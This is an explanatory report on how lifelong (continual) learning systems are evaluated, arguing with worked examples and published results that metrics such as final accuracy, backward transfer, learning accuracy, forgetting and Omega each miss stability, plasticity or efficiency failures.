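# Why no single metric suffices for lifelong learning systems: measuring stability, plasticity and efficiency together

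## What does lifelong learning ask of a system, and how is it tested?

Lifelong learning, often called continual learning, is the branch of machine learning that deals with systems that face tasks one after another and must keep learning for as long as they are in use. Such a system has to keep its existing skills and acquire new ones without using too much data, memory or computation. Researchers score these systems with a range of measures, and whether any one is enough depends on what lifelong learning requires and how it is tested.

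### Learning tasks in sequence

In ordinary supervised training, engineers collect all the examples first, shuffle them, and pass them through a neural network many times. After each small batch, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) to reduce its errors on that batch. Shuffling matters because the method assumes that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so that any batch is a fair sample of everything the network has to know. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) point out in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* that a sequence of tasks breaks this assumption, because the learner may see a long run of examples from one task before it sees any from the next.

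Suppose a network has learned task A and now trains on task B alone. The training error counts only mistakes on B, so training will change weights to reduce those mistakes even when A depends on them. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) describes how this leads to catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of performance on old tasks caused by training on new ones.

Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) show in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the network has room for both tasks, since the same network learns both when they are mixed together. They also recount that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 instead showed drastic losses after even a little training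 on new material. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget so much less.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that large language models also forget old tasks, but cautions that a model that fails an old task may still have the relevant knowledge. A different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can restore its performance. A drop in test score therefore doesn't show whether the knowledge is lost.

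A tennis player who takes up badminton can illustrate stability, plasticity and efficiency. Stability is how much tennis skill the player keeps after a winter of playing only badminton. Plasticity is how well the player learns badminton, given that years of tennis have trained a firm wrist and badminton requires a loose one. Efficiency is how little practice, time and effort the player needs to learn badminton and retain the tennis. For a machine, it is how little data, computation and memory it needs to learn its tasks and retain them.

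The conflict between stability and plasticity is known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, describe four possible outcomes when a network is given a new task: it may learn the task and keep the old ones, learn it at their expense, keep the old ones but fail to learn it, or fail at both. Plasticity may also decline over time, so that a network learns an early task easily and a much later one hardly at all. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines whether a model that has already trained for an extended period can still improve on new data within a fixed training budget.

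Efficiency matters because a system can avoid forgetting by brute force. The tennis player could repeat every old tennis session alongside the badminton ones, but would soon run out of time. The machine equivalent is replay, which means storing or generating examples of old tasks and training on them alongside new ones. Replay in small amounts is a standard and useful technique. Replaying everything prevents forgetting but requires ever more storage and computation. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to giving each task its own model.

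Learning one task can also help with another. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a later task, as when footwork and timing carry over from tennis to badminton. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on an earlier task, as when a season of badminton sharpens the player's reflexes at the tennis net. Either kind can be negative, and catastrophic forgetting is strongly negative backward transfer.

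### Three conditions from a DARPA programme

In March 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines to address a practical problem. In DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), the programme manager, Hava Siegelmann, complained that preparing a system for a new kind of situation meant taking it out of service and retraining it on additional data. The teams that joined the programme built systems for simulated driving, drone flight, robots searching a house, open-world exploration and the strategy game StarCraft. Scores from these domains can't be compared directly, so the evaluators needed a definition of lifelong learning that applied to all of them.

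The statement they arrived at appears in Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*. It consists of three conditions, which they assert are necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. Continuous learning. The system learns a changing stream of tasks, some new and some recurring, and keeps consolidating new information so that its performance improves, while it copes with noise and irrelevant input.
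2. Transfer and adaptation. As learning goes on, the system does better on average on the next task it meets, whether or not it has met that task before, and it maintains performance while the current task changes rapidly.
3. Scalability. The system continues to learn over an arbitrarily long lifetime with limited resources, such as memory and time.

These line up only roughly with stability, plasticity and efficiency. Continuous learning is where stability mostly lives, since a system that loses old tasks is consolidating nothing, though the condition asks for improvement as well as retention. Transfer and adaptation asks for more than plasticity. A system that learned each new task from scratch, equally well every time, would be perfectly plastic and would still fail the condition, because its earlier learning would have brought it nothing. Scalability is efficiency stretched over a long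 working life. ("Arbitrarily long" has to be read with some charity; Baker and colleagues take it relative to the timescales on which the application normally operates.)

They describe the conditions as "partially independent", meaning that a system can satisfy one and not another.

### How a test runs

In Baker and colleagues' procedure, evaluators test a system over a lifetime, which is one complete run through a sequence of alternating test and training blocks. The system starts ready to deploy, possibly after some preliminary training on a fixed dataset. In the first test block, it attempts every task in the set before it has trained on any of them, which gives a starting score for each. In each training block, it gets experience of a single task and updates itself as it goes. The evaluators then test it again on every task, including those it has not yet trained on.

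During test blocks, the evaluators switch learning off so that the system's weights don't change. Otherwise the system would learn from each test, and its scores would depend partly on how often and in what order the evaluators tested it. The comparison with a tennis player fails here, because a person can't play a test match without learning something from it. The rule is still used after the DARPA programme. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026), which trains language models on a sequence of tasks, also requires that evaluation leave the learner unchanged.

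Experimenters choose the order and length of the training blocks. In what Baker and colleagues call a condensed scenario, the system trains on each task in one long block, long enough to master it, and never trains on it again. This tests how well skills last after training on them stops. A dispersed scenario splits the same experience into shorter blocks, typically a third as long, and runs through all the tasks three times, in a new random order each time, to show how the system copes with frequent switching. Either scenario can include variants of a task that differ enough that the system must learn each one separately, such as tennis on clay at night and tennis on grass by day.

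One lifetime is weak evidence because scores vary with the order of the tasks and with randomness in training. The variation is particularly large in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Evaluators therefore run several lifetimes and average the scores. Baker and colleagues calculate how many are needed by assuming that a measure's values follow a normal distribution. They allow an error of one standard deviation in the estimated mean, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, which gives a minimum of 11 lifetimes. One standard deviation is a large error to allow, and they acknowledge that 11 is probably too few.

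A score on a task is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a system reaches 70% on its third task, perhaps the two earlier tasks interfered, or perhaps the third task is hard and 70% is excellent. To separate these possibilities, evaluators train a single-task expert, a copy of the system that learns only that task. They then join all the lifelong learner's training blocks on the task end to end and compare the resulting learning curve with the expert's over the same amount of experience. If the lifelong learner's curve is lower, learning other tasks has hurt its performance on this one, but its curve can also be higher when the other tasks have helped. This comparison requires an extra training run for every task.

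These tests are simpler than real life because the blocks have clear boundaries, set by someone outside the system. Meinert and colleagues want agents that learn without being given such boundaries, in one uninterrupted lifetime where mistakes have lasting consequences. They regard marked task boundaries and resets as simplifications that make controlled study tractable. Without blocks, though, it is much harder to tell which training caused which change in performance, and most current measures depend on knowing this.

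### The accuracy matrix

For classification tasks, where the system sorts inputs into categories and the score is the share it gets right, there is a standard way to lay out the results. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced it after observing that most earlier work reported only average performance across all tasks. Their alternative was to test the model on all T tasks each time it finishes learning one, and to put the scores in a table, the accuracy matrix R. The entry R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is such a matrix for three tasks, with invented numbers in per cent:

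| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 95 | 52 | 49 |
| After training on task 2 | 80 | 90 | 55 |
| After training on task 3 | 65 | 84 | 91 |

Each row shows the system's scores on all tasks at one point in training, and each column tracks the score on one task over time. The first column falls from 95 to 80 to 65 as the system forgets the first task. The diagonal (95, 90, 91) shows the score on each task just after the system learned it. Entries below the diagonal are scores on tasks learned earlier. Entries above it are scores on tasks the system has not trained on yet, and measures of forward transfer use these.

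Three summary numbers come out of this table. Final average accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the last row, the average over all tasks once training is over:

ACC = [R(T,1) + R(T,2) + … + R(T,T)] / T

In the example this is (65 + 84 + 91) / 3 = 80. Learning accuracy (LA) is the mean of the diagonal:

LA = [R(1,1) + R(2,2) + … + R(T,T)] / T

which gives (95 + 90 + 91) / 3 = 92. Backward transfer, written BWT when computed as a difference, is the average change from the diagonal to the last row. It covers only the first T − 1 tasks, since nothing comes after the last one that could affect it:

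BWT = [(R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1))] / (T − 1)

The first task lost 30 points and the second lost 6, so BWT is −18. A positive value would mean that later learning had, on average, improved performance on the earlier tasks.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined ACC and BWT. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) names and defines learning accuracy (LA), and reports it alongside ACC and BWT, which it labels slightly differently (ACC is "retained accuracy"). *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026) still computes final average accuracy and LA from the same table, and treats LA as the measure of plasticity.

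The three numbers are tied together by arithmetic. Subtract LA from ACC and the last task drops out, leaving the summed changes on the earlier tasks divided by T, so that

ACC = LA + BWT × (T − 1) / T

In the example, 80 = 92 − 12. Given the number of tasks, any two of the measures therefore determine the third, but ACC alone determines neither of the others.

The matrix does not measure learning speed if it has only one row per task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that one can add rows by testing more often, even after every training example, and then each column becomes a learning curve.

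Averaging across a row also assumes that the scores share a scale, as percentages do. Rewards in reinforcement learning often don't, because one task may give rewards in single digits and another in thousands, with no upper limit on either. Baker and colleagues therefore compare a system's performance on a task only with its own performance on that task at another time, or with that of the task's single-task expert, and average only after making those comparisons.

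## Can a learner meet one requirement and fail another?

Baker and colleagues call their three conditions "partially independent", which is their main reason for scoring a lifelong learner on several measures. Evaluators in the DARPA programme found early on that no single metric would cover all the conditions.

A lifelong learning system must meet several requirements, and it can fail one while meeting the rest. A metric that measures only one requirement gives the same good score to a system that meets them all and to one that fails a different requirement. Evaluators therefore have to measure every requirement to know whether a system meets them all.

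The case against using a single metric rests mostly on the claim that a system can fail one requirement while meeting the others. Three hypothetical learners, each failing a single requirement, show that this is possible.

### Two learners with the same average

Suppose two systems each learn three tasks in order. One is rigid. It reaches 90% on the first task and then hardly changes, perhaps because its designers froze most of its weights. It gets only 60% on each of the next two tasks, but its accuracy on earlier tasks never drops. The other is forgetful. It reaches 90% on each task as it arrives, then falls to 60% on that task after learning others.

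| | Just after learning tasks 1, 2, 3 | At the end, on tasks 1, 2, 3 | ACC | LA | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid learner | 90, 60, 60 | 90, 60, 60 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Forgetful learner | 90, 90, 90 | 60, 60, 90 | 70 | 90 | −30 |

Final average accuracy (ACC) is 70% for both the rigid learner and the forgetful learner. A longer sequence of tasks wouldn't separate them if the pattern continues, because each would still have one task at 90% and all the others at 60%. The 90% task is the first one for the rigid learner and the most recent one for the forgetful learner.

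Which learner is better depends on the job. A delivery robot that moves to a new building every month and seldom goes back would do better with the forgetful learner's profile, while a medical system that learned the most common disease first would do better with the rigid one's. Meinert and colleagues would count the robot's decline on old buildings as a failure of stability only if those skills were still useful. They also warn against confusing stability with immutability. A method can preserve old abilities by restricting new learning, so they want evaluators to assess stability and plasticity together.

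Ordinary design choices push systems towards one profile or the other. *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory* (2023) sets out the training objectives of several well-known methods side by side. One of them, Learning without Forgetting, minimises a sum of two errors:

total error = error on the new task + λ × departure from the old network's predictions

A large λ makes it hard for the network to learn new tasks, and a small one lets it forget old ones. Replay has a similar setting that designers may not notice, which is the mix of current and old tasks in each training batch. If half of each batch comes from the current task and the other half is spread evenly over nine old tasks, the current task has nine times the weight of any old one. The same paper identifies this as a built-in bias towards the current task, and finds that the Bias Correction method has a bias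 towards old tasks.

### Why one average fits many learners

The tie between the two learners follows from the identity that links ACC to learning accuracy (LA) and backward transfer (BWT):

ACC = LA + BWT × (T − 1) / T

The same ACC can result from different combinations of LA and BWT. With three tasks and an ACC of 70, LA could be 70 with a BWT of 0, or 90 with a BWT of −30. LA could also be 60 with a BWT of +15 if the system learns poorly at first and improves on old tasks later. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) likewise notes that average accuracy "mixes" performance on the current task with retention and interference, so it does not isolate plasticity.

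A high ACC leaves less room for hidden forgetting, and an ACC near 100 rules out severe forgetting, because LA can't exceed 100. With three tasks, BWT could be as low as −45 if ACC is 70, but no lower than −7.5 if ACC is 95.

Further down the scale, real systems do tie in this way. Riemer and colleagues trained several learners on 20 tasks made from images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed pattern for each task. Three of their learners finished almost level:

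| Learner | ACC | LA | Average change after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate small network for each task | 55.80 | 55.80 | none |
| One network with no protection against forgetting | 55.42 | 69.18 | −13.76 |
| Gradient Episodic Memory with 200 stored examples | 55.42 | 79.84 | −24.42 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato include the last task in their average change, so here LA plus the change equals ACC exactly. The separate networks can't forget, because later training never changes them, but each is small and learns less well. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), their proposed method, keeps some old examples and adjusts any weight change that would increase the error on them. With so few examples stored, GEM learned new tasks much better than the separate networks did, but then lost the whole advantage by forgetting. The two final scores are only approximately equal, since the separate networks'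 score had a standard deviation of almost five points across runs.

In *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning*, Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks. The network had to choose among all the classes it had met so far, without being told which task a picture came from. Final accuracy was 49.4% for standard replay and 49.5% for their own method, CoP2L, which selects the examples it trains on. Average forgetting (BWT with the sign reversed) was 42 points for replay and 22 for CoP2L. The identity therefore implies an LA of about 87 for replay and about 70 for CoP2L.

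They report LA directly for an easier test, CIFAR-10 with its ten classes split into five tasks, so the arithmetic can be checked. Replay's final accuracy and forgetting on that test imply an LA of 95.6, and the reported figure is 95.5.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's early advice was to choose, between two models with similar ACC, the one with larger backward and forward transfer. But the identity implies that at equal ACC, the model with the larger BWT always has the lower LA. In one of their experiments, on rotated digits, separate networks finished at 56% with no forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to training to protect old tasks, finished at 55% with a BWT of −19. The rule favours the separate networks, although the identity gives them an LA of 56 against about 73 for elastic weight consolidation. This preference for stability over plasticity is defensible, since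 a retained skill needs no rechecking, but a reader who sees only ACC and BWT could easily miss it.

### Measuring only forgetting, or only learning

BWT alone is a worse guide than ACC, because a network that never learns anything shows no forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) gives a less extreme example with two models. After learning a second task, one model's accuracy on the first task falls from 100% to 80%, and the other's falls from 40% to 30%. The second model looks better because it lost fewer percentage points, but it was much less accurate to begin with and lost a larger share of its initial accuracy.

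A learner can meet one requirement and fail another, as GEM did in Riemer and colleagues' tests on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. With each alphabet as a task, GEM had the best backward transfer of the methods they compared, an average gain of 14 points. But its final accuracy was only 18%, because it had scored about 4% on each task just after training on it. Their own method, Meta-Experience Replay, gained only 6 points but finished at 75%.

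LA alone has the opposite problem, because a network can score highly on it and still forget what it learned. Comeau and colleagues compared the LA of six methods on CIFAR-10, and a network with no protection against forgetting scored highest, at 97%. Its final ACC was just under 20%, about what a network would score if it knew only the two classes in the last task.

Some researchers take such cases as a reason to rely on average accuracy (ACC). *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) calls it "an already exhaustive measure" of performance and moves transfer and forgetting to an appendix. The paper points out that any method that restrains learning of the current task could show high backward transfer (BWT) and low final accuracy. It also objects that BWT assumes performance on a task peaks when training on it ends, whereas replay can raise it later.

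These are good reasons not to rank systems by BWT alone, but they don't make ACC sufficient. ACC is enough for someone who is about to stop training, will use the system equally often on every task, and doesn't mind how many resources training used. A lifelong learner has more tasks to come, and we can't tell from its ACC whether it will learn the next one to 60% or 90% accuracy.

### A learner with perfect retention and a growing bill

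The third invented learner stores all its data and retrains on everything it has seen each time a new task arrives. At every test, it scores 90% on every task it has learned. Its ACC and LA are both 90 and its BWT is 0, so measures of accuracy on learned tasks show no problem.

The trouble is the amount of work. Call the training data for one task a task-load, and suppose that the rigid and forgetful learners each process three task-loads over three tasks. The retraining learner processes one, then two, then three, which makes six. For T tasks the total is

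1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1) / 2

so ten tasks need 55 task-loads instead of 10, and a hundred tasks need 5,050 instead of 100. Storage also grows with every task. None of this appears in the accuracy matrix, which has no entry for cost.

Real methods with nearly equal accuracy can also differ greatly in computing time. In an easier version of the CIFAR-10 test, where the network is given each picture's task, Comeau and colleagues' method reached 99.0% accuracy after 65 seconds. A rival method, CCLIS, reached 98.8% after 2,534 seconds, about 39 times as long. Both lost less than half a point of accuracy to forgetting.

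Suppose an evaluator requires an LA of at least 85, a BWT no lower than −5, and no more than one task-load of training per task. The rigid learner fails only on LA, the forgetful learner only on BWT, and the retraining learner only on the training limit. If the evaluator drops any one requirement, the learner that fails only that requirement wrongly passes.

### How far the argument reaches

Baker and colleagues don't prove that their conditions are necessary and sufficient, and it is hard to see how they could, since the conditions serve as a definition. Someone with few tasks and cheap storage could reasonably drop scalability, and would then find nothing wrong with the retraining learner. But the rigid and forgetful learners would still show that the remaining requirements need separate measures.

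The list of conditions, or of measures for them, could also be too short. Baker and colleagues expect a system to recover quickly when it returns to a task it has got worse at, but they tried and failed to devise a measure of this. The argument shows that one measure is too few, but it doesn't show that any particular set is complete.

The conditions overlap, and Baker and colleagues note that a system with strong transfer should also compare well with a single-task expert. Measures of these conditions therefore provide some of the same evidence. But if even one possible system could meet one condition and fail another, passing a measure of the first doesn't guarantee that a system meets the second.

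A single yes-or-no verdict on whether a system is a lifelong learner would still require every measurement. Baker and colleagues set a threshold for each measure: zero for the average change in performance on a task after training on it, and one for their ratios, such as performance relative to a single-task expert. An evaluator could require a system to clear every threshold, but a "no" wouldn't show why the system failed. The rigid and forgetful learners might both fail, although they need opposite repairs. A weighted score needs the same measurements, and someone has to choose the weights.

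Real systems, like the invented learners, can do well on one measure and badly on another, which is evidence against using one measure in place of the rest. Comeau and colleagues compared six methods on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of network, and in both, the higher a method's LA, the more it forgot. LA therefore predicts how the methods rank on forgetting, but a good score on one goes with a bad score on the other. LA is also a poor guide to how much a method forgets. On one of the networks, unprotected training and replay differ by less than two points in LA and by 80 points in forgetting.

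In Riemer and colleagues' results on rotated digits, by contrast, the two methods with the highest LA also have the best backward transfer. The relation between these measures evidently depends on the methods and the benchmark, and the DARPA systems provide a wider test of it.

Even a strong correlation among existing systems might not last once developers select for one measure. A developer who targets only backward transfer (BWT) can raise it to zero by freezing the network's weights after the first task.

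## Which measures capture stability and plasticity, and what does each miss?

Every measure of stability or plasticity compares two scores. Evaluators can compare a learner's score on a task with its score just after training on that task, its best score so far, its score before any training, or the score of another system trained on all the data at once. The choice of comparison score determines which failures the measure can detect.

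Most of the examples use the invented learner from the accuracy matrix, whose backward transfer (BWT) was −18. Its accuracy went from 95% to 80% to 65% on task 1, from 52% to 90% to 84% on task 2, and from 49% to 55% to 91% on task 3.

### What a system keeps

BWT uses only the final test. Performance maintenance (PM), the stability measure in the DARPA battery, uses every test after training on a task:

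PM = average over tasks of the average of [score at a later test − score just after the most recent training on that task]

The learner's score on task 1 is 15 points below its baseline at one later test and 30 points below at the next, an average loss of 22.5. On task 2 it loses 6 points. Task 3 has no later test, so PM is the average change on the first two tasks, −14.25. A negative PM indicates forgetting. PM also works when tasks recur, because its baseline resets each time the system retrains on a task.

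Baker and colleagues are inconsistent about that baseline. Their definition of PM uses performance when the system first had the opportunity to learn the task, their discussion uses an average of its most recent training performance, and their pseudo-code uses the test that follows the most recent training block. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022), the technical guide to the battery, also uses that test, and this report uses it as the baseline for PM from here on.

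The choice of baseline can change the sign of PM. Suppose a system reaches 60 on a task, drops to 50 while it trains on something else, returns to the task and reaches 90, then drops to 80 after another period away. PM is −10 if each change is measured from the most recent training on the task, since the score fell by 10 points both times. If the baseline is instead the 60 reached after the first training, the changes are −10 and +20, which average +5, and the later improvement hides the forgetting.

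PM measures how much performance changes, not how good it is, so a system that stays at 20% and one that stays at 95% both score 0. New and colleagues add that if a system soon reaches its ceiling, PM approaches zero over a long lifetime because performance can't improve any further. The same system could therefore get different PM values in a short test and a long one.

The battery's version of backward transfer (BT) is a ratio, which isolates the effect of one task on another:

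BT = score on an old task just after learning a new one / score on the old task just before

Learning task 2 lowered the learner's score on task 1 from 95% to 80%, so BT for that pair is 80/95, or 0.84. The average over all three pairs is 0.86. A value below 1 indicates interference, and the separate values show which task caused it.

The pseudo-code for BT uses a different formula, the contrast (after − before) / (after + before). Baker and colleagues added it because a ratio is undefined when the earlier score is zero and can become extremely large when that score is near zero. For the same drop from 95% to 80%, the contrast is −0.09. No change gives a contrast of 0, instead of a ratio of 1. Their published results are ratios, which they find easier to interpret.

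BT can miss a slow decline because it compares only neighbouring tests. If each of ten new tasks takes 5% off the current score on the first task, every ratio is 0.95 and so is their average, but the final score is only about 60% of the original. If the original score was 90, PM on that task would be about −21, which makes the decline much more obvious. BT also counts only the first value for each pair of tasks, so it misses any harm that a task does when the system learns it again.

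Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a forgetting measure that starts from the best score the system has ever had on the task:

forgetting on a task = best score at any earlier test − current score

Forgetting is the drop from a task's highest earlier accuracy to its current accuracy, averaged over all tasks except the latest. For example, if accuracy on a task goes from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.5 as training moves on to other tasks, forgetting is 0.3. Backward transfer (BWT) would show a loss of only 0.2 because it ignores the temporary rise to 0.8. Forgetting therefore addresses the objection in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* that performance on a task may peak some time after training on it ends.

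Forgetting alone doesn't reveal the temporary rise either, since a steady fall from 0.8 to 0.5 also gives 0.3. Reporting both measures reveals it, because if forgetting is 0.3 and BWT is −0.2, the system must at some point have scored 0.1 higher than it did just after training.

All these measures can also show forgetting when the test has only become harder. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) finds this bias in both average forgetting and average accuracy. If the system has to choose among all the classes it has met so far, pure guessing is right 50% of the time with two classes and 10% of the time with ten, so accuracy on old classes can fall just because there are more wrong answers to choose from.

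*Feature Aggregation for Efficient Continual Learning of Complex Facial Expressions* (Geoffroy, Maumy and Prevost, 2025) illustrates the problem with a system that fits a separate statistical model to each facial expression and doesn't refit it when new expressions arrive. Accuracy on the older expressions still fell, and the forgetting measure included that loss. Since the old models hadn't changed, the likely cause is competition from the new ones.

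### Why a system that learns nothing doesn't forget

Suppose a network guesses among ten options on every task and is right 10% of the time at every test. Its PM, BWT and forgetting are all 0, and its BT is 1. Each of these measures subtracts or divides one of the system's scores by another, so a score that never moves gives a perfect result however low it is. (If the number of options grew, its accuracy would fall and it would seem to forget.)

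In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2018) trained GeppNet, which stores and replays all its training data, on 100 types of sound and then on photographs of 200 bird species. Afterwards, its accuracy on the sounds was still 91% of that of a reference network trained offline. Its accuracy on the birds was 0.5%, the same as random guessing. GeppNet had learned and retained the sounds, but a measure of retention alone would not show that it had failed completely at the second task.

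A milder case appears in Hallak and Kem (2025), *Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting*. They trained networks to forecast conditions at 12 monitoring stations in Beijing, with each of 11 seasons as a new task. Their scores are forecasting errors, so lower is better. For temperature, a network with no protection against forgetting had an average forgetting of 1.32. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) cut this to 0.05. But EWC had the worst final error of the six methods, 50.74 against 44.94 for the unprotected network, because it learned each new season poorly.

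The tuning may be partly to blame. Hallak and Kem searched for settings that kept average forgetting below 0.1, and the penalty they chose for EWC on temperature was 100 times as strong as on wind speed and 10,000 times as strong as on fine-particle pollution. A search that aims for low forgetting can easily end up with a rigid system. (The temperature figures roughly fit the paper's own formulas. The figures for the other two quantities don't, so they are weaker evidence.)

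The whole DARPA battery has the same gap, as a completely frozen system would show. Its PM would be 0, and its BT and FT (forward transfer) would both be 1. The remaining two measures are ratios that compare the system with single-task experts. Those experts are copies of the same system, so they would learn nothing either, and both ratios would be 1. All five values would exactly equal their thresholds. Raw scores would reveal the problem, and Baker and colleagues recommend setting a simple performance threshold for each environment to check whether a system has learned at all.

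### What a system learns

Learning accuracy (LA) is the average across tasks of the model's score on each task just after training on it. It is the most direct measure of plasticity in the accuracy matrix, and it was 92 for the invented learner. *Continual Normalization* (2022) describes LA as a measure of a model's ability to acquire new knowledge, and reports it with final average accuracy (ACC) and the forgetting measure.

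A low LA would reveal the network that guesses, but it doesn't show whether the learner is rigid or the task is hard. An LA of 60% is poor if the tasks are easy and excellent if the best achievable accuracy is 62%. LA can also include the benefit of earlier training. A network already trained on similar pictures might score 88% before a task begins and 90% afterwards, and its LA would be 90% even though it gained only two points on the task.

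Chaudhry and colleagues deal with task difficulty by adding a reference model. They call their measure intransigence, meaning the inability to learn a new task:

intransigence on task k = reference model's accuracy on task k − learner's accuracy on task k just after training on it

The reference model trains on the data from tasks 1 to k together. If it reaches 95% on task 3, the invented learner's 91% gives an intransigence of 4 points. If the learner scored only 60%, a reference score of 62% would suggest that the task is hard, while 95% would suggest that the learner is rigid. Intransigence is negative when learning the tasks in sequence works better than learning them together, which Chaudhry and colleagues interpret as positive forward transfer.

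They expect intransigence to matter most when a system must choose among all the classes it has met but has no old data, because it must then learn to tell new classes from old ones without examples of the old ones. In their experiments, storing a few representative examples of old tasks reduced intransigence significantly.

Intransigence is a gap, so it doesn't reflect weaknesses that the learner and the reference share. Geoffroy and colleagues found an intransigence close to zero throughout training, yet their best system finished with an average accuracy of only 57.5%. They explain that fitting a separate model to each expression makes the order of the tasks irrelevant, so learning in sequence does no harm. They also acknowledge that the whole system is limited because some of the image features come from a network trained only on the basic expressions. If the reference has the same limitation,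 the gap can still be near zero.

Intransigence is as blind to forgetting as LA is, and both ignore how long the system took to reach its score.

### Why a head start differs from the ability to learn

Measures of forward transfer look at a task before the system has trained on it. The version from the accuracy matrix, FWT, is the average gain over an untrained network:

FWT = [(R(1,2) − b(2)) + … + (R(T−1,T) − b(T))] / (T − 1)

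Here b(j) is the untrained network's accuracy on task j. If b(j) is 50% for every task, the invented learner starts 2 points above the untrained network on task 2 and 5 points above it on task 3, so its FWT is 3.5. FWT detects skills that carry over without further training, so *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) links forward transfer to zero-shot learning, the ability to perform a task without having seen any examples of it.

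The DARPA battery's FT is a ratio and isolates the effect of a single task:

FT = score on an untrained task just after learning another task / score on the untrained task just before

Training on task 2 raised the learner's accuracy on task 3 from 49% to 55%, so FT for that pair is 1.12. One passage in Baker and colleagues' paper limits FT to the first two tasks in a sequence, but their pseudo-code and *Lifelong Learning Metrics* both include every pair in which the learner has not yet trained on the second task. The learner's average FT over all those pairs is 1.05, with the same 50% starting point.

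New and colleagues warn that forward transfer (FT) depends heavily on the starting score. A rise from 1 to 2 gives an FT of 2, while a rise from 50 to 51 gives 1.02. They also point out that transfer may run from one task to another but not back, and that FT means little if the training block was too short for the system to learn the first task properly.

FWT and FT both measure performance only up to the point when training on the new task begins, so they miss how well the system then learns the task. On the first day of badminton, a tennis player might do no better than a beginner but overtake the beginner within a week. Another player might start well and never improve. The second player would score higher on forward transfer, although only the first can learn.

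FT missed the main strength of META-KFO, one of two configurations of a system that classified household objects in the DARPA programme. META-KFO learns how to adapt quickly, but its answers on a task don't change until data from that task arrives. Its FT was therefore exactly 1.00 in every run, almost the same as the 1.01 of the other configuration, DF-CNN. But META-KFO scored 3.40 on sample efficiency (SE), while DF-CNN scored 1.61. SE compares a system with a single-task expert on how high and how soon learning levels off.

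Baker and colleagues chose the head start because they wanted a single value that would work in every domain, and because analysing how whole learning curves change could require a lot of computation. They also call FT a measure of plasticity, which is misleading if plasticity means the ability to learn a new task when it arrives. FT is better evidence of whether old knowledge helps with new tasks.

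Another limitation of FWT is that it can understate transfer in classification. If each task introduces classes with new labels, the network hasn't learned to predict those labels before it trains on them, so its FWT will probably be close to zero even if earlier training has given it features that make the new classes much easier to learn.

New and colleagues describe a supplementary measure of learning itself, Cumulative Gain. It fits a trend line to performance in each training block, scores the block +1 if the line rises, 0 if it is flat and −1 if it falls, then averages the scores. Two rising blocks, one flat and one falling would average 0.25. This could help detect a system that gradually loses the ability to learn, but it scores a tiny rise the same as a large one. Any average of 0 or more also counts as a pass, so even a frozen system would pass.

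### Comparing with a system trained on everything

Omega compares the whole performance of a lifelong learner with that of an offline model, which has access to all the data at once. Hayes, Kemker and colleagues (2018), in *New Metrics and Experimental Paradigms for Continual Learning*, define it as

Ω = average over tests of [learner's accuracy on everything seen so far / offline model's accuracy at the same point]

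The invented learner averages 95% after one task, 85% after two and 80% after three. If the offline model scores 95% each time, the ratios are 1.00, 0.89 and 0.84, and Ω is 0.91. A value of 1 means that the learner does as well as the offline model on average. Ω can exceed 1 if the learner outperforms the offline model. *Selective Replay Enhances Learning in Online Continual Analogical Reasoning* (2021) uses the measure because dividing by the offline score makes results easier to compare across different task orders.

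Ω is good at detecting the damage done by sequential training. Hayes and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of household objects, showing it each picture only once. With the pictures shuffled, Ω was 0.881. When the pictures arrived in runs showing the same object, as they would for a robot, Ω fell to 0.255. A nearest-neighbour method, which labels each new picture like the most similar one it has stored, scored highest in the second test, at 0.863. This method needs more memory with every picture, which Ω doesn't measure, so Hayes and colleagues also ask researchers to report memory use over time.

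Omega can't distinguish a failure of stability from a failure of plasticity. The rigid and forgetful learners, which tied on ACC, also have the same Omega whatever the offline model scores, because both average 90% after one task, 75% after two and 70% after three.

Kemker and colleagues' experiment with sounds and birds produced almost the same tie between real systems. They used an earlier form of Omega and reported retention and new learning separately:

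| System | Accuracy kept on sounds, relative to the offline network | Accuracy on birds just after training | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeppNet | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.461 |
| PathNet | 0.069 | 0.540 | 0.469 |

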